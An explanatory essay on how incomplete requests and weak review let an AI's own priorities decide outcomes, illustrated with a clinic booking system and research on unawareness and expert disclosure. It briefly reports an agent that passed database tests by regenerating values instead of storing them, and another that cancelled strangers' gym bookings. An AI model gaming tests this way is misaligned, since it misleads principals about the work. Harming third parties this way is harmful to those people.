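# When people cannot say what they want from AI in fields they do not know

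## What does it mean to be unable to say what you want done?

People now hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out work. Someone who wants a website or a data analysis describes the result, and the agent chooses the steps. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older software, where the user picks each operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line. Describing a result is far less work than producing it, but a description leaves many choices open. The paper's example, "Write me a TODO app", doesn't specify the programming language, the devices the app should run on or its features.

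AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend, without harmful side effects. This is harder when people hand over tasks in fields they do not know. They may be unable to judge the finished work. They may also be unable to ask for the right thing, because they do not know which constraints, tradeoffs and failure cases to mention.

### The request and the review

An AI's principal is the person or group it acts for. The word comes from law and economics, and AI companies have adopted it. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the "constitution" Anthropic published for its model Claude ranks the company first among Claude's principals, then the businesses that deploy the model, then the end users. The request is everything the principal tells the AI about the task before or during the work. The review is the principal's check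 of what the AI produces.

For example, the owner of a small physiotherapy clinic asks an AI agent to build an online booking system that also stores patient notes. She says how much she will pay and how the pages should look. She does not mention encryption (scrambling the stored notes so that a thief cannot read them), who may read the notes, how long the system keeps them, whether anyone can restore the backups, or what happens when two patients book the same slot. The agent will either deal with each of these without her instructions or ignore it.

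The specification gap consists of the matters that must be settled for the task but that she does not state. There are at least five here. The verification gap consists of what someone would have to check but she cannot. She can open the site on her phone, book a pretend appointment and see whether the logo is in the right place, but she cannot tell whether the notes are encrypted or whether last night's backup would load.

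The same person usually has both gaps, but either can exist without the other. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. A written brief set out all the requirements, and participants could reopen it at any time, so they had almost nothing left to specify. In two of the six tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, having warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. Advanced programmers succeeded 57.1% of the time and beginners 16.7%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so only the direction of the difference deserves much weight. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In 34 of the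 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even with a perfect brief, the clinic owner would be about as likely to miss a defect as those beginners, or more likely, since the beginners could at least read the code.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people can safely automate a task they could never fully specify, provided it is practical for them to verify the outcome. Its examples are protein folding and mathematical proof, where nobody needs to retrace how the AI reached an answer if the answer is easy to check. Similarly, a clinic owner who asks for a "calm and friendly" website has given little guidance on its design, but she will know within seconds whether she likes the page. Checking the result can make up for a vague request, but only on matters she knows to look at.

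Checking work against a request cannot recover what the request left out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a formal proof that a program meets its written requirements establishes nothing about a requirement nobody wrote down. People who audit coding benchmarks have to separate failures of verification, where the tests miss a violated requirement, from faults in the task description. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 AI solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and found that 1,545 of them, about a third, violated a requirement of the task. In another case, the task description never made clear how a program should handle a file name containing a colon, and many AI solutions did not support such names. Yao and colleagues counted this as a defect of the prompt and did not hold it against the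 AI.

When ordinary users don't know what matters in a spreadsheet, they tend to find it hard both to write the request and to review the result. In the interviews for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions and began with broad prompts that left out assumptions and constraints. Participants were also often unsure what to check in the results, and all of them wanted a "second pair of eyes".

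### Four reasons for silence

An unstated requirement is a constraint, tradeoff or failure case that matters to the principal's interests but is missing from the request. Software engineers met these long before AI agents existed, in interviews with customers about what they needed. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a panel paper from that field, lists reasons customers fail to pass on what they know. They may conceal it for their own advantage, miss its value, lack the words for it, or not realise they know it. Concealment is not relevant here, because a person who hides something is able to say it. The clinic owner's omissions have four other explanations, which call for different responses.

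She would not think to mention the rule against double booking, because two patients obviously cannot lie on one treatment table at ten o'clock. People leave things like this out all the time. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that this makes communication efficient as long as both sides share the same understanding of what went unsaid. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), people who wrote instructions for expert colleagues kept them short and left out the norms a competent peer would know, but felt they had to spell out such norms for an AI.

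The assumption can fail badly. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names. The agent's program achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. Hardly anyone would think to specify that a database must save its data, and the researchers admit that they had not.

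The owner decides every day who may read the notes, but she cannot put the rule into words. The receptionist sees names and times, a colleague covering a holiday reads the full notes for that week's patients, and a student on placement sees some of them, depending on who else is in the room. If asked for the rule, the owner will give one that she herself breaks within days.

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, ran 34 simulated interviews between one analyst and customers who had ideas for new software. They trace some of the communication problems to procedural knowledge, which people use when they do something but find hard to put into words. An analyst can also misunderstand what a customer does say. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing with "something that can change" in its movement. The analyst thought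 she meant the frequency and didn't ask further. She meant the direction, which became clear only when she later described choosing "three in this direction, two in this direction".

The trouble with the backups is unawareness. Schipper's survey of the formal literature, *Unawareness* (2014), defines this as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". An owner can ask whether her backups work if she is unsure, but not if it has never occurred to her that a backup can exist and still fail to load. The person she is talking to may be unaware too. Ferrari and colleagues discussed a smart elevator with a customer at length, covering many functions and safety issues, but neither side raised certification because neither knew about it.

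Something like this probably explains much of what Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets that people had made with AI coding tools, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. According to the researchers, some of the tools made an app public unless its maker changed the setting. The chief executive of Replit, one of the toolmakers, replied that users can change it "with a single click", and another company said two of the apps were public on purpose. Nobody has counted how many owners didn't know their apps were public, how many were careless and how many were fine with it. But users have to know about the setting to change it. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said of his own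 mother, who builds apps this way, "I don't think she will think about role-based access", which means showing each kind of user only what their job requires.

People can also know a fact without realising that it is relevant. An art historian in Ferrari's interviews wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, but he did not realise that this mattered. The problem emerged because the analyst happened to ask which digital format the pictures were in. *RealSWE* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on realistic requests, offers a similar explanation for prompts that lack detail: users may omit the behaviour they want from a bug fix because they do not recognise the value of stating it.

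How long to keep the notes is different again, because the owner has no preference to report. Old notes help when a patient returns after six years with the same knee problem, but keeping them means a leak would expose more records. She has never weighed one against the other, so even the right question would not reveal a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects the terrain a boot can handle. Asking the novice what lug depth they want doesn't help until someone explains what it does.

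Sometimes people have not yet worked out even their goal. A physician told Ferrari's analyst that his proposed diagnostic software should reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, but later he began describing patients to whom general practitioners had given the wrong drug. When the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said his new main objective was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that designers of conventional software could mostly take the user's intention as given, whereas a person using a language model may not know what the task should be. The specification gap therefore includes cases where people have not yet formed an intention, as well as cases where what they write differs from what they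 intend.

Leaving out encryption can fall under more than one heading, because the goal and the means can go unstated for different reasons. The owner would consider it too obvious to say that the notes must be safe, but she may not know that keeping them safe involves encryption or that somebody has to hold the keys.

Only some of this comes from lack of expertise. Experts leave out what seems obvious as often as anyone, and perhaps more often, because more seems obvious to them. Trouble putting something into words can also come from skill. The owner cannot state her access rule because she has applied it so often that she no longer needs a rule. Unawareness comes most clearly from inexperience, though the elevator example shows that everyone in a meeting can share it. Unformed preferences usually come from inexperience too, but experts also have them when a choice is new. Krentsel and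 colleagues imagine a manager who doesn't see the need for human approval of refunds until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Expertise is also specific to a field. The owner may be an excellent physiotherapist, and her request would be hard to fault if it were about treating knees.

### Narrow and ambitious aims

This bears on an old hope in alignment research, that an AI might be safe and useful without understanding anyone's deepest values. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes two extremes of what it could mean for an AI to learn what someone wants. An ambitious learner learns the person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing their goals after their death, and in the meantime it might act quite differently from how they would, if it judged that this served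 what they really want. A narrow learner learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new problems. Applied to AI in general, narrow alignment means serving a principal's present, limited wishes, while ambitious alignment means pursuing what the principal, or humanity, values in the long run.

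Christiano thought the ambitious project very hard. It requires working out people's preferences on questions where they are uncertain and contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and then extending those preferences to technologies nobody has seen. He saw no clear way to do this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow project looked "relatively tractable" because people can state a near-term wish and usually tell whether they got it. He doubted that narrow learning would be enough in the end, because a sufficiently clever machine could make plans far better than human ones and people would want to use them. But he expected the narrow approach to go further than his colleagues assumed, partly because an AI could learn robust goals such as keeping its user in effective control.

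The narrow approach still has the advantage of being easier to check. In *Claude's new constitution*, a 2026 forum discussion of the Anthropic document, one commenter objected that Anthropic was far too optimistic about ambitious value learning. The commenter argued that if developers give a system complicated goals, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign.

Christiano accepted that people would leave some of what they want unsaid. A narrow learner has to pick up the wish not to inconvenience anyone, for example, which people already have but tend not to state. Similarly, he would allow a narrow AI to correct only errors that the user "would be able to recognize as such". Someone scheduling an appointment can recognise a bad time, and a programmer has a fair chance of recognising a botched fix.

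The clinic owner has a very narrow wish. She wants patients to be able to book online, but she cannot state much of what a sound system requires, and she might not recognise a bad one until her patients' notes appeared in search results. What does it mean for an AI to serve only her present wishes on matters where she can neither say what she wants nor tell whether she has got it?

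## How does an incomplete request make the outcome depend on the AI's values?

The agent that builds the clinic's booking system has to produce a system in which a thief either can or cannot read the patients' notes. The owner gave no instructions about this, so something else determines the outcome. The argument that the AI's own values determine it has five premises.

1. More than one possible result satisfies the request. Call the set of results that satisfy it R.
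2. The AI delivers one result, so it has to choose from R. Ignoring a matter is one way of choosing.
3. It chooses the member of R that ranks highest by its own standards.
4. Some members of R are better for the principal than others.
5. Her review does not show her whether she received a good one.

If all five premises are true, the result depends on how the AI ranks matters the principal never raised, even if it follows her instructions exactly. Some of the premises are more certain than others. Requests nearly always leave something open, but it is less obvious that an AI has a stable ranking, and the usefulness of review varies greatly between kinds of work.

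The damage has a simple measure. Write V(x) for the value of a result x to the principal, and a for the result the AI chooses. Then

loss = (the highest V(x) of any x in R) − V(a).

The loss is zero if the AI chooses the best result that her words allow, and it is never negative. Here, a "value" of the AI is anything that leads it to settle questions her request leaves open one way rather than another, such as a considered view about privacy or a habit of preferring short programs that it picked up in training.

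Economists have studied a closely related choice since Bengt Holmström's 1977 thesis. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), a principal announces which solutions she will accept, and an agent looks for the acceptable solution that suits the agent best. In one of their examples, a regulator lets two companies propose how to structure a merger, and the companies look for the structure that pays them most. An AI can likewise choose the option that suits it best among those the clinic owner's request allows, even if it doesn't profit from the choice. Unlike the regulator's deliberately chosen set, the owner's R contains whatever she failed to rule out.

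### Sixty-four booking systems

Suppose the booking system involves only six yes-or-no choices: whether it carries the clinic's logo and colours, runs on a hosting plan within the owner's budget, encrypts the notes, tests every month that the backups load, shows each member of staff only the notes their job requires, and deletes a patient's notes eight years after the last visit. These choices give 2⁶ = 64 possible systems. The owner asks for the logo and colours and a hosting plan within budget, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 systems in R.

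We can give each open choice an invented value in points to represent what the owner would think of it if she understood the choices, which she currently does not.

| Open choice | Points if yes | Best for the owner | Privacy-minded AI | Convenience-minded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the notes | +40 | yes | yes | no |
| Test the backups monthly | +30 | yes | no | yes |
| Limit which staff read which notes | +20 | yes | yes | no |
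| Delete notes after eight years | −10 | no | yes | no |
| **Value of the system** | | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| **Loss** | | 0 | 40 | 60 |

An experienced engineer could defend the choices of either the privacy-minded AI or the convenience-minded one. The privacy-minded AI skips the backup tests because each test puts a full copy of the notes on a second machine, and the notes might leak from there. The convenience-minded AI tests the backups. It leaves the notes unencrypted because anyone who lost the key would lose the notes, and it lets all the staff read everything so that they can cover for one another. It also never deletes anything, in case somebody wants it later.

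The two systems differ on all four open matters, but both fully satisfy the request and look the same to the owner. On her phone, she sees the same logo and calendar. When she logs in, she can read every note under either design because she is the owner. If the clinic starts with no old records, the deletion rule won't delete anything for eight years.

An AI with no priorities, which settled the four matters by tossing coins, would produce a system worth 40 points on average, more than the convenience-minded AI's system is worth. So an AI can have sensible, consistent values and still serve this owner worse than random choices would.

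Adding "encrypt the notes" to the request would cut R from sixteen systems to eight. It would raise the value of the convenience-minded AI's system from 30 to 70, but would change nothing with the privacy-minded AI, which was going to encrypt the notes anyway. How much an extra requirement helps therefore depends on which AI receives it, and someone who doesn't know the AI's habits cannot tell which requirements are worth adding. Counting the remaining systems doesn't show how much a requirement helps either. If the colour of the buttons were also open, specifying it would halve R without reducing the loss by much.

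A third AI strongly dislikes the clinic's logo and would always buy the most expensive hosting available. The request rules out acting on either preference, and the AI obeys. It happens to rank the systems exactly as the owner would on the four matters the request leaves open, so it delivers the system worth 90 points and the loss is zero.

An AI can therefore disagree with its principal about many things and still serve her perfectly, as long as they agree about the matters she left open. Even there, they need to agree only on which of the sixteen systems is best. How the AI ranks the other fifteen matters only if that system becomes unavailable. If the hosting company turned out not to support encryption, for example, the AI would move to its next choice, and she might get a worse system than she could have had because the two ranked the rest differently.

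The formula leaves out harm caused by the instruction itself. If the cheap hosting plan could not run backup tests, the best system in R would be worth 60 points instead of 90. The formula would give a loss of zero for that system, although the owner's instruction had lowered the best result she could get by 30 points. Even an AI that shared all her values could not recover those points by obeying her, so it would have to tell her that the instruction was a bad idea.

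### Does the AI really have a ranking?

The safest premise is that requests leave things open, but the size of R depends on more than the request's wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats a request as underspecified only when the request and its context together fail to determine the actions the user intended. An agent with the clinic's staff handbook on file may already have the answer to who reads what. But this definition assumes that the user intended particular actions. The owner never intended anything about backup tests, so more context about her intentions would not settle what to do about them, though context about her interests might.

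The idea of an AI choosing "by its own ranking" is more doubtful. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some of them out of the prompts and measured how often the models met them anyway. The models often did, but inconsistently, and their handling of unstated requirements was more likely than their handling of stated ones to get worse with a new model version. Some of this behavior is closer to the coin tosses above than to values.

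This makes little difference to the owner's loss, because the result still depends on something inside the AI that she did not choose and cannot see. But it does affect what anyone can do about it. People can learn to ask for backup tests if an AI always neglects them, but they won't know to ask if it neglects them only on some days or starts to after an update. Listing every requirement did not solve the problem in these experiments, since the models followed a long prompt with all the requirements less well than a shorter one. Those were the models of early 2025, and newer ones may well handle long lists better, but the owner would still have to write the list.

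Most of the choices a request leaves open are trivial, so the premise that some members of R are better than others fails for them. A programmer who builds the booking system has to name hundreds of variables, and the owner loses nothing whichever names the programmer picks. A huge R can therefore be harmless, while an R of only two systems can include one that ruins the clinic.

### What facts can settle

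An AI can fill some gaps in a request once it knows enough. For example, every owner wants a backup that loads. A rough test is whether two well-informed people, both doing their best for the owner, would still disagree about how to fill the gap. They would agree on whether two patients can use one treatment table at the same time, and on how long the local law requires a clinic to keep its notes. They might well disagree about how much longer the clinic should keep them. They might also disagree about whether a parent who books for a sixteen-year-old should see the physiotherapist's notes, where the law leaves that open. Knowing more about software would not settle either question.

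In the worked example, knowing more facts could prevent much of the loss. Suppose both AIs learn that the hosting company keeps a spare key in a safe place, and that the backup tests can run on an encrypted copy. The convenience-minded AI no longer has a reason to avoid encryption, and the privacy-minded AI no longer has a reason to avoid the tests. Both AIs now choose encryption and the tests. The privacy-minded AI delivers a system worth 80 points and the convenience-minded AI one worth 70, so the losses fall from 40 and 60 points to 10 and 20. The AIs still disagree about how to weigh privacy against convenience.

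Better-informed AIs would therefore probably reduce the problem without removing it, and the size of the reduction would depend on the task. In the invented figures, most of the value comes from encryption and backups, where knowing more facts helps. But in a system for teenagers' counselling records, what parents may see could matter more than everything else.

The value judgments also expose a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the owner has a definite value for every system. She has no preference yet about old notes, so the −10 in the table assumes she would decide to keep them once someone explained the choice. She might just as easily decide that deletion was worth +10, and then the losses in the original table would be 30 and 70. Until she forms a preference, no figure is correct, and whoever explains the choice to her may influence her answer.

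Even a preference she already has can be hard to identify. She might tell every new patient that the notes are strictly confidential, but keep her password on a sticky note at reception. An AI that tries to act on her real wishes has to decide whether her words or her actions better reflect them. That is a value judgment too, even for an AI that is good at guessing what people want.

### The burning building

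The best-known warning about incomplete wishes is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. He imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which her body is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre.

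If the user forbids explosions, the mother could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule blocks one disaster and leaves the others, because the user is trying to judge in advance every way she could leave the building. The user would also like her to be unburnt and not terrified, and would weigh the rescue against the life of a dog differently from the life of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie would be safe only if it shared all of the wisher's standards, and then it would not need to hear a wish.

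In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complicated those values are, and so how much a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could predict. In the clinic example, an AI may likewise know that the owner would give encryption 40 points and still rank the systems by how easy they are to maintain. Knowing her wishes reduces the loss only if the AI chooses according to them.

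Yudkowsky's conclusion is stronger than what the loss formula implies. The AI that hated the clinic's logo served the owner perfectly without sharing all her standards. The conclusions differ because R is much larger in Yudkowsky's example. The Outcome Pump can bring about almost anything physically possible, so agreeing with the user about everything in R means agreeing about nearly everything. Yudkowsky also points out that the user cannot foresee which values a given route will involve. An agent choosing among sixteen booking systems needs to agree with the owner about only four things. Most real tasks lie between these two, and the more an AI can do, the closer its task comes to the Outcome Pump's.

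Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical model of a person who cares about several attributes of the world but names only some of them. A robot then increases the named attributes as far as it can. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every attribute the person failed to name is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still trade a little of an unnamed attribute for a little more of a named one, so it would not have finished.

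Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of their four levels. The squares of these levels cannot add up to more than 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. An algorithm that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1. If zero is the lowest possible level, diversity and well-being fall to zero and the total drops to about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can grow without limit if an unnamed attribute can fall far enough and no achievable gain elsewhere would make up for it.

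*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures in bits how much a designer would have to tell an AI, where one bit is enough to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. By that measure, the owner's request supplies about two bits and leaves out four. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In the paper's example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. A moderately capable agent can be useful, so the danger comes from very high capability.

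No one in these models wants to harm the principal. The robot's objective doesn't include diversity, and it does damage because it has a use for the resources and never stops pursuing that objective. In the clinic example, each AI builds a working system, charges the agreed price and stops, yet the owner still loses 40 or 60 points. Her problem can arise without a superhuman maximiser, a literal-minded machine or an expert who deliberately hides options.

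Common sense, the most natural remedy for genies, does not solve this problem either. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes measuring how far an agent's behaviour departs from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. A friend fetching you a coffee would not bring back a bag of raw beans, though you never ruled it out. Their later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), describes an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, and anybody can see what was wrong with that.

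A reasonable member of the public has no view on whether to run monthly backup tests. Schneier and Raghavan want separate benchmarks for fields such as medicine and law. Those benchmarks could use the standards of competent professionals, which would probably catch an agent that forgot about backups altogether. The standards would not settle how long to keep old notes, because competent professionals disagree about that. An AI could score perfectly and still leave the owner with a system she would have rejected had she understood it.

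The models in *What Prompts Don't Say* often met requirements that nobody had mentioned, so Schneier and Raghavan go too far when they say that AI does not yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. As agents get better at common sense, failures like the exploding buildings and cancelled gym bookings should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining losses will probably be like the clinic's.

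### When review repairs the request

Review can make up for a poor request if it lets the principal tell good members of R from bad ones. Rejecting a result then works like adding a sentence to the request. This works for the "calm and friendly" website, which the owner can judge on sight. If the four open choices in the booking system were as visible as the look of a page, and she could judge each separately, she would need at most four corrections to get from any of the sixteen systems to the best one. With thirty such choices, she would need at most thirty corrections, even though R would contain more than a billion systems.

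Kleinberg and Kleinberg show how much a principal can achieve just by refusing bad work. In their main model, the agent examines several candidate solutions and shows the principal only one. She announces in advance that she will reject any solution worth less to her than some threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, she can expect at least half the value she would get by examining all the candidates herself, however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers and even if she doesn't know what those interests are.

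In the clinic example, a threshold of 70 points would leave three acceptable systems out of sixteen. The privacy-minded AI would deliver one worth 80 points, and the convenience-minded AI one worth 70. But a threshold only helps if the principal can tell what a proposed solution is worth to her, and the owner cannot tell a system worth 30 points from one worth 90. All sixteen systems look acceptable to her whatever threshold she announces, so R stays the same size.

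Problems that the clinic owner cannot spot herself may take years to show up, and many never will. Suppose each clinic has a 3% chance each year of needing its backups. After five years, about 86% of owners whose backups do not load would still not know. They would be satisfied and might recommend the AI to other clinics. The other 14% would have learned what they should have asked for only when they needed the backups, too late for it to help.

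Some flaws also come to light much faster than others. If the access rules are too strict, a receptionist who cannot open a file soon complains, and somebody changes the setting. If they are too loose, the work goes smoothly until a note leaks, which nobody can undo. An owner who adjusts the system in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, whatever she would have chosen with full information.

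Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a principal in their model does better if she can revise the robot's objective at regular intervals. She bases each revision on how the robot has divided up the resources so far, so she has to be able to see that division. The clinic owner can see how her pages look and revise that part of her request, but she could do so every week for a year and never think to mention the backups.

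### A request that a computer can check

Checking comes closest to perfect in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked the proof, so nobody had to read all of it.

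Here the request is the formal statement of the theorem, and R contains every valid proof of it. The AI made many choices that no mathematician specified, but none of them could make the theorem false. If only truth matters, all the proofs in R are equally good, so the loss is zero whatever the AI prefers. But proofs also differ in how much they teach, and the Lean and Mathlib communities end their announcement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. A formal statement can't require a proof to be instructive, so how much this one teaches depended on what the AI and Alpöge happened to produce.

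An expert still had to write the statement to be proved. The statement is in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it separately from the proof, and specialists in both Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The caution was justified. Loeffler and Stoll recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the first version of the statement they announced might have been trivially false. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at the number 1, but Lean requires one, so the library assigns an arbitrary value there. If that value had been zero, it would have counted as a counterexample. Loeffler and Stoll knew the subject as well as anyone, yet they had nearly asked the wrong question,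 and it took two other mathematicians of the same calibre, Buzzard and Ellenberg, to notice. The value later turned out not to be zero.

Errors of this kind are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The code also allows zero, which Lean counts as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would see this immediately, but other statements are much harder to read. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

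Nobody could prove the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the mistake would at least be noticed. A statement that asks for too little is more dangerous because it can still be proved. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Their automated checks raised 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be false alarms or repeats from different versions of the same collection, but 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. One problem asked for an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version asked only for the inequality, so an AI could pass without finding those cases. Xena reports that of 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not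 said that the code stated it, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

Each of the clinic owner's omissions means that she asks for too little. Leaving out encryption makes the agent's job easier, and nothing fails as a result. A computer could in principle check a booking system as strictly as Lean checks a proof, but someone would first have to define a sound booking system in a formal language. The owner could not write that definition, and if someone else wrote it, she could not tell whether it left out the backups.

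## What happens when the expert knows of options the client does not?

A mechanic who diagnoses a grinding noise in a car also sells the repair. If the mechanic replaces the gearbox and the noise stops, the owner still doesn't know whether a cheaper part would have been enough. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described this problem in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Earlier work had separated search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers through use. Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer has to take on trust even after use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

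In the clinic's booking system, the logo is a search quality and the calendar's ease of use is an experience quality. Encryption is a credence quality, even if the owner asks for it.

Darby and Karni's customers at least know what to ask about. A patient who doubts the diagnosis can have a second surgeon check the appendix, but the clinic owner would not think to ask anyone about backup tests. Over the past two decades, economists have modeled this more extreme case, in which an expert knows of options or risks the client has never conceived of and decides which to mention.

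### Why silence gives nothing away

Making someone aware of a possibility is different from giving them information about it. Li and Schipper (2026), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, give the example of telling a house buyer that the neighbour "may or may not" have a prescriptive easement, a right to use part of the land acquired through long use. The statement is true of every house, so it contains no information. But a buyer who had never heard of such easements can now ask whether this house has one. In the same way, "your backups may or may not load" would tell the clinic owner nothing about her system, but it would still be very useful to her because she could then ask whether they do.

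If a seller could easily prove that a used car has never been in a crash but doesn't, buyers usually assume that it has. Sellers of sound cars therefore offer the proof, and only sellers of the worst cars keep quiet. This reasoning fails when buyers don't know that there is anything to prove. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) makes this point, drawing on Schipper's earlier work with Heifetz and Meier. An owner who has never heard of backup tests won't find it odd that an agent doesn't mention them.

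Whether experts mention something then depends on whether doing so benefits them. Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing the whole range of costs a contractor might face. Contractors whose costs are higher than she imagined tell her, because otherwise she would never offer them enough, but no contractor tells her that costs could be lower than she imagined. In one of their examples, an economics professor having her house remodelled hears about the things that could make the job more expensive than she thought, but not about those that could make it cheaper.

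Li and Schipper find a similar pattern in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A seller who chooses what to reveal leaves bidders unaware only of features that lower the object's value on average. Winners who don't know about those features pay more on average than they would if they knew.

### The broker's choice

*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) gives an example with an investor, a broker and three assets, here called A, B and C. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The investor's payoff depends on both the asset and the exchange rate, but the broker's depends only on the asset, perhaps because some assets pay a higher commission.

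| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor has never thought about exchange rates, so he can't ask for one asset if the rate is favourable and another if it isn't. He has to pick a single asset. He knows that on average A is worth 2, B is worth 3 and C is worth 1, so he picks B, which gives him 3 and the broker 2.

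If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would ask for A when the rate is favourable and B when it is not. This would give him (4 + 6)/2 = 5 and the broker (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The broker expects this, and so does not explain exchange rates.

Both of them do worse because she stays silent. The investor gets 3 and the broker gets 2, whereas a contract that uses C at the favourable rate and B at the unfavourable one would give the investor (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and the broker (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The investor could promise her that contract in return for the explanation, but he cannot describe it until she has explained.

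Piermont's solution is a standing offer, in which the investor signs a contract for B that holds unless the broker agrees to replace it. Telling him about exchange rates can no longer hurt her, since she can always insist on B and her 2 points. Once she has told him, he looks for the contract that suits him best among those that give her at least 2. Three assets and two exchange rates allow nine contracts, six of which meet that condition. The best of these for him is C at the favourable rate and B at the unfavourable one, which gives him 4 and her 3.

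The paper gives a different contract as the improvement, with A at the favourable rate and C at the unfavourable one. This seems to be a misprint, because it would give the investor only 2, less than he gets from B. The first version, *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont, 2023), uses the same example with a politician and a climate scientist, and its contract would also leave the politician worse off than before. The argument still holds, because a contract that benefits both sides exists.

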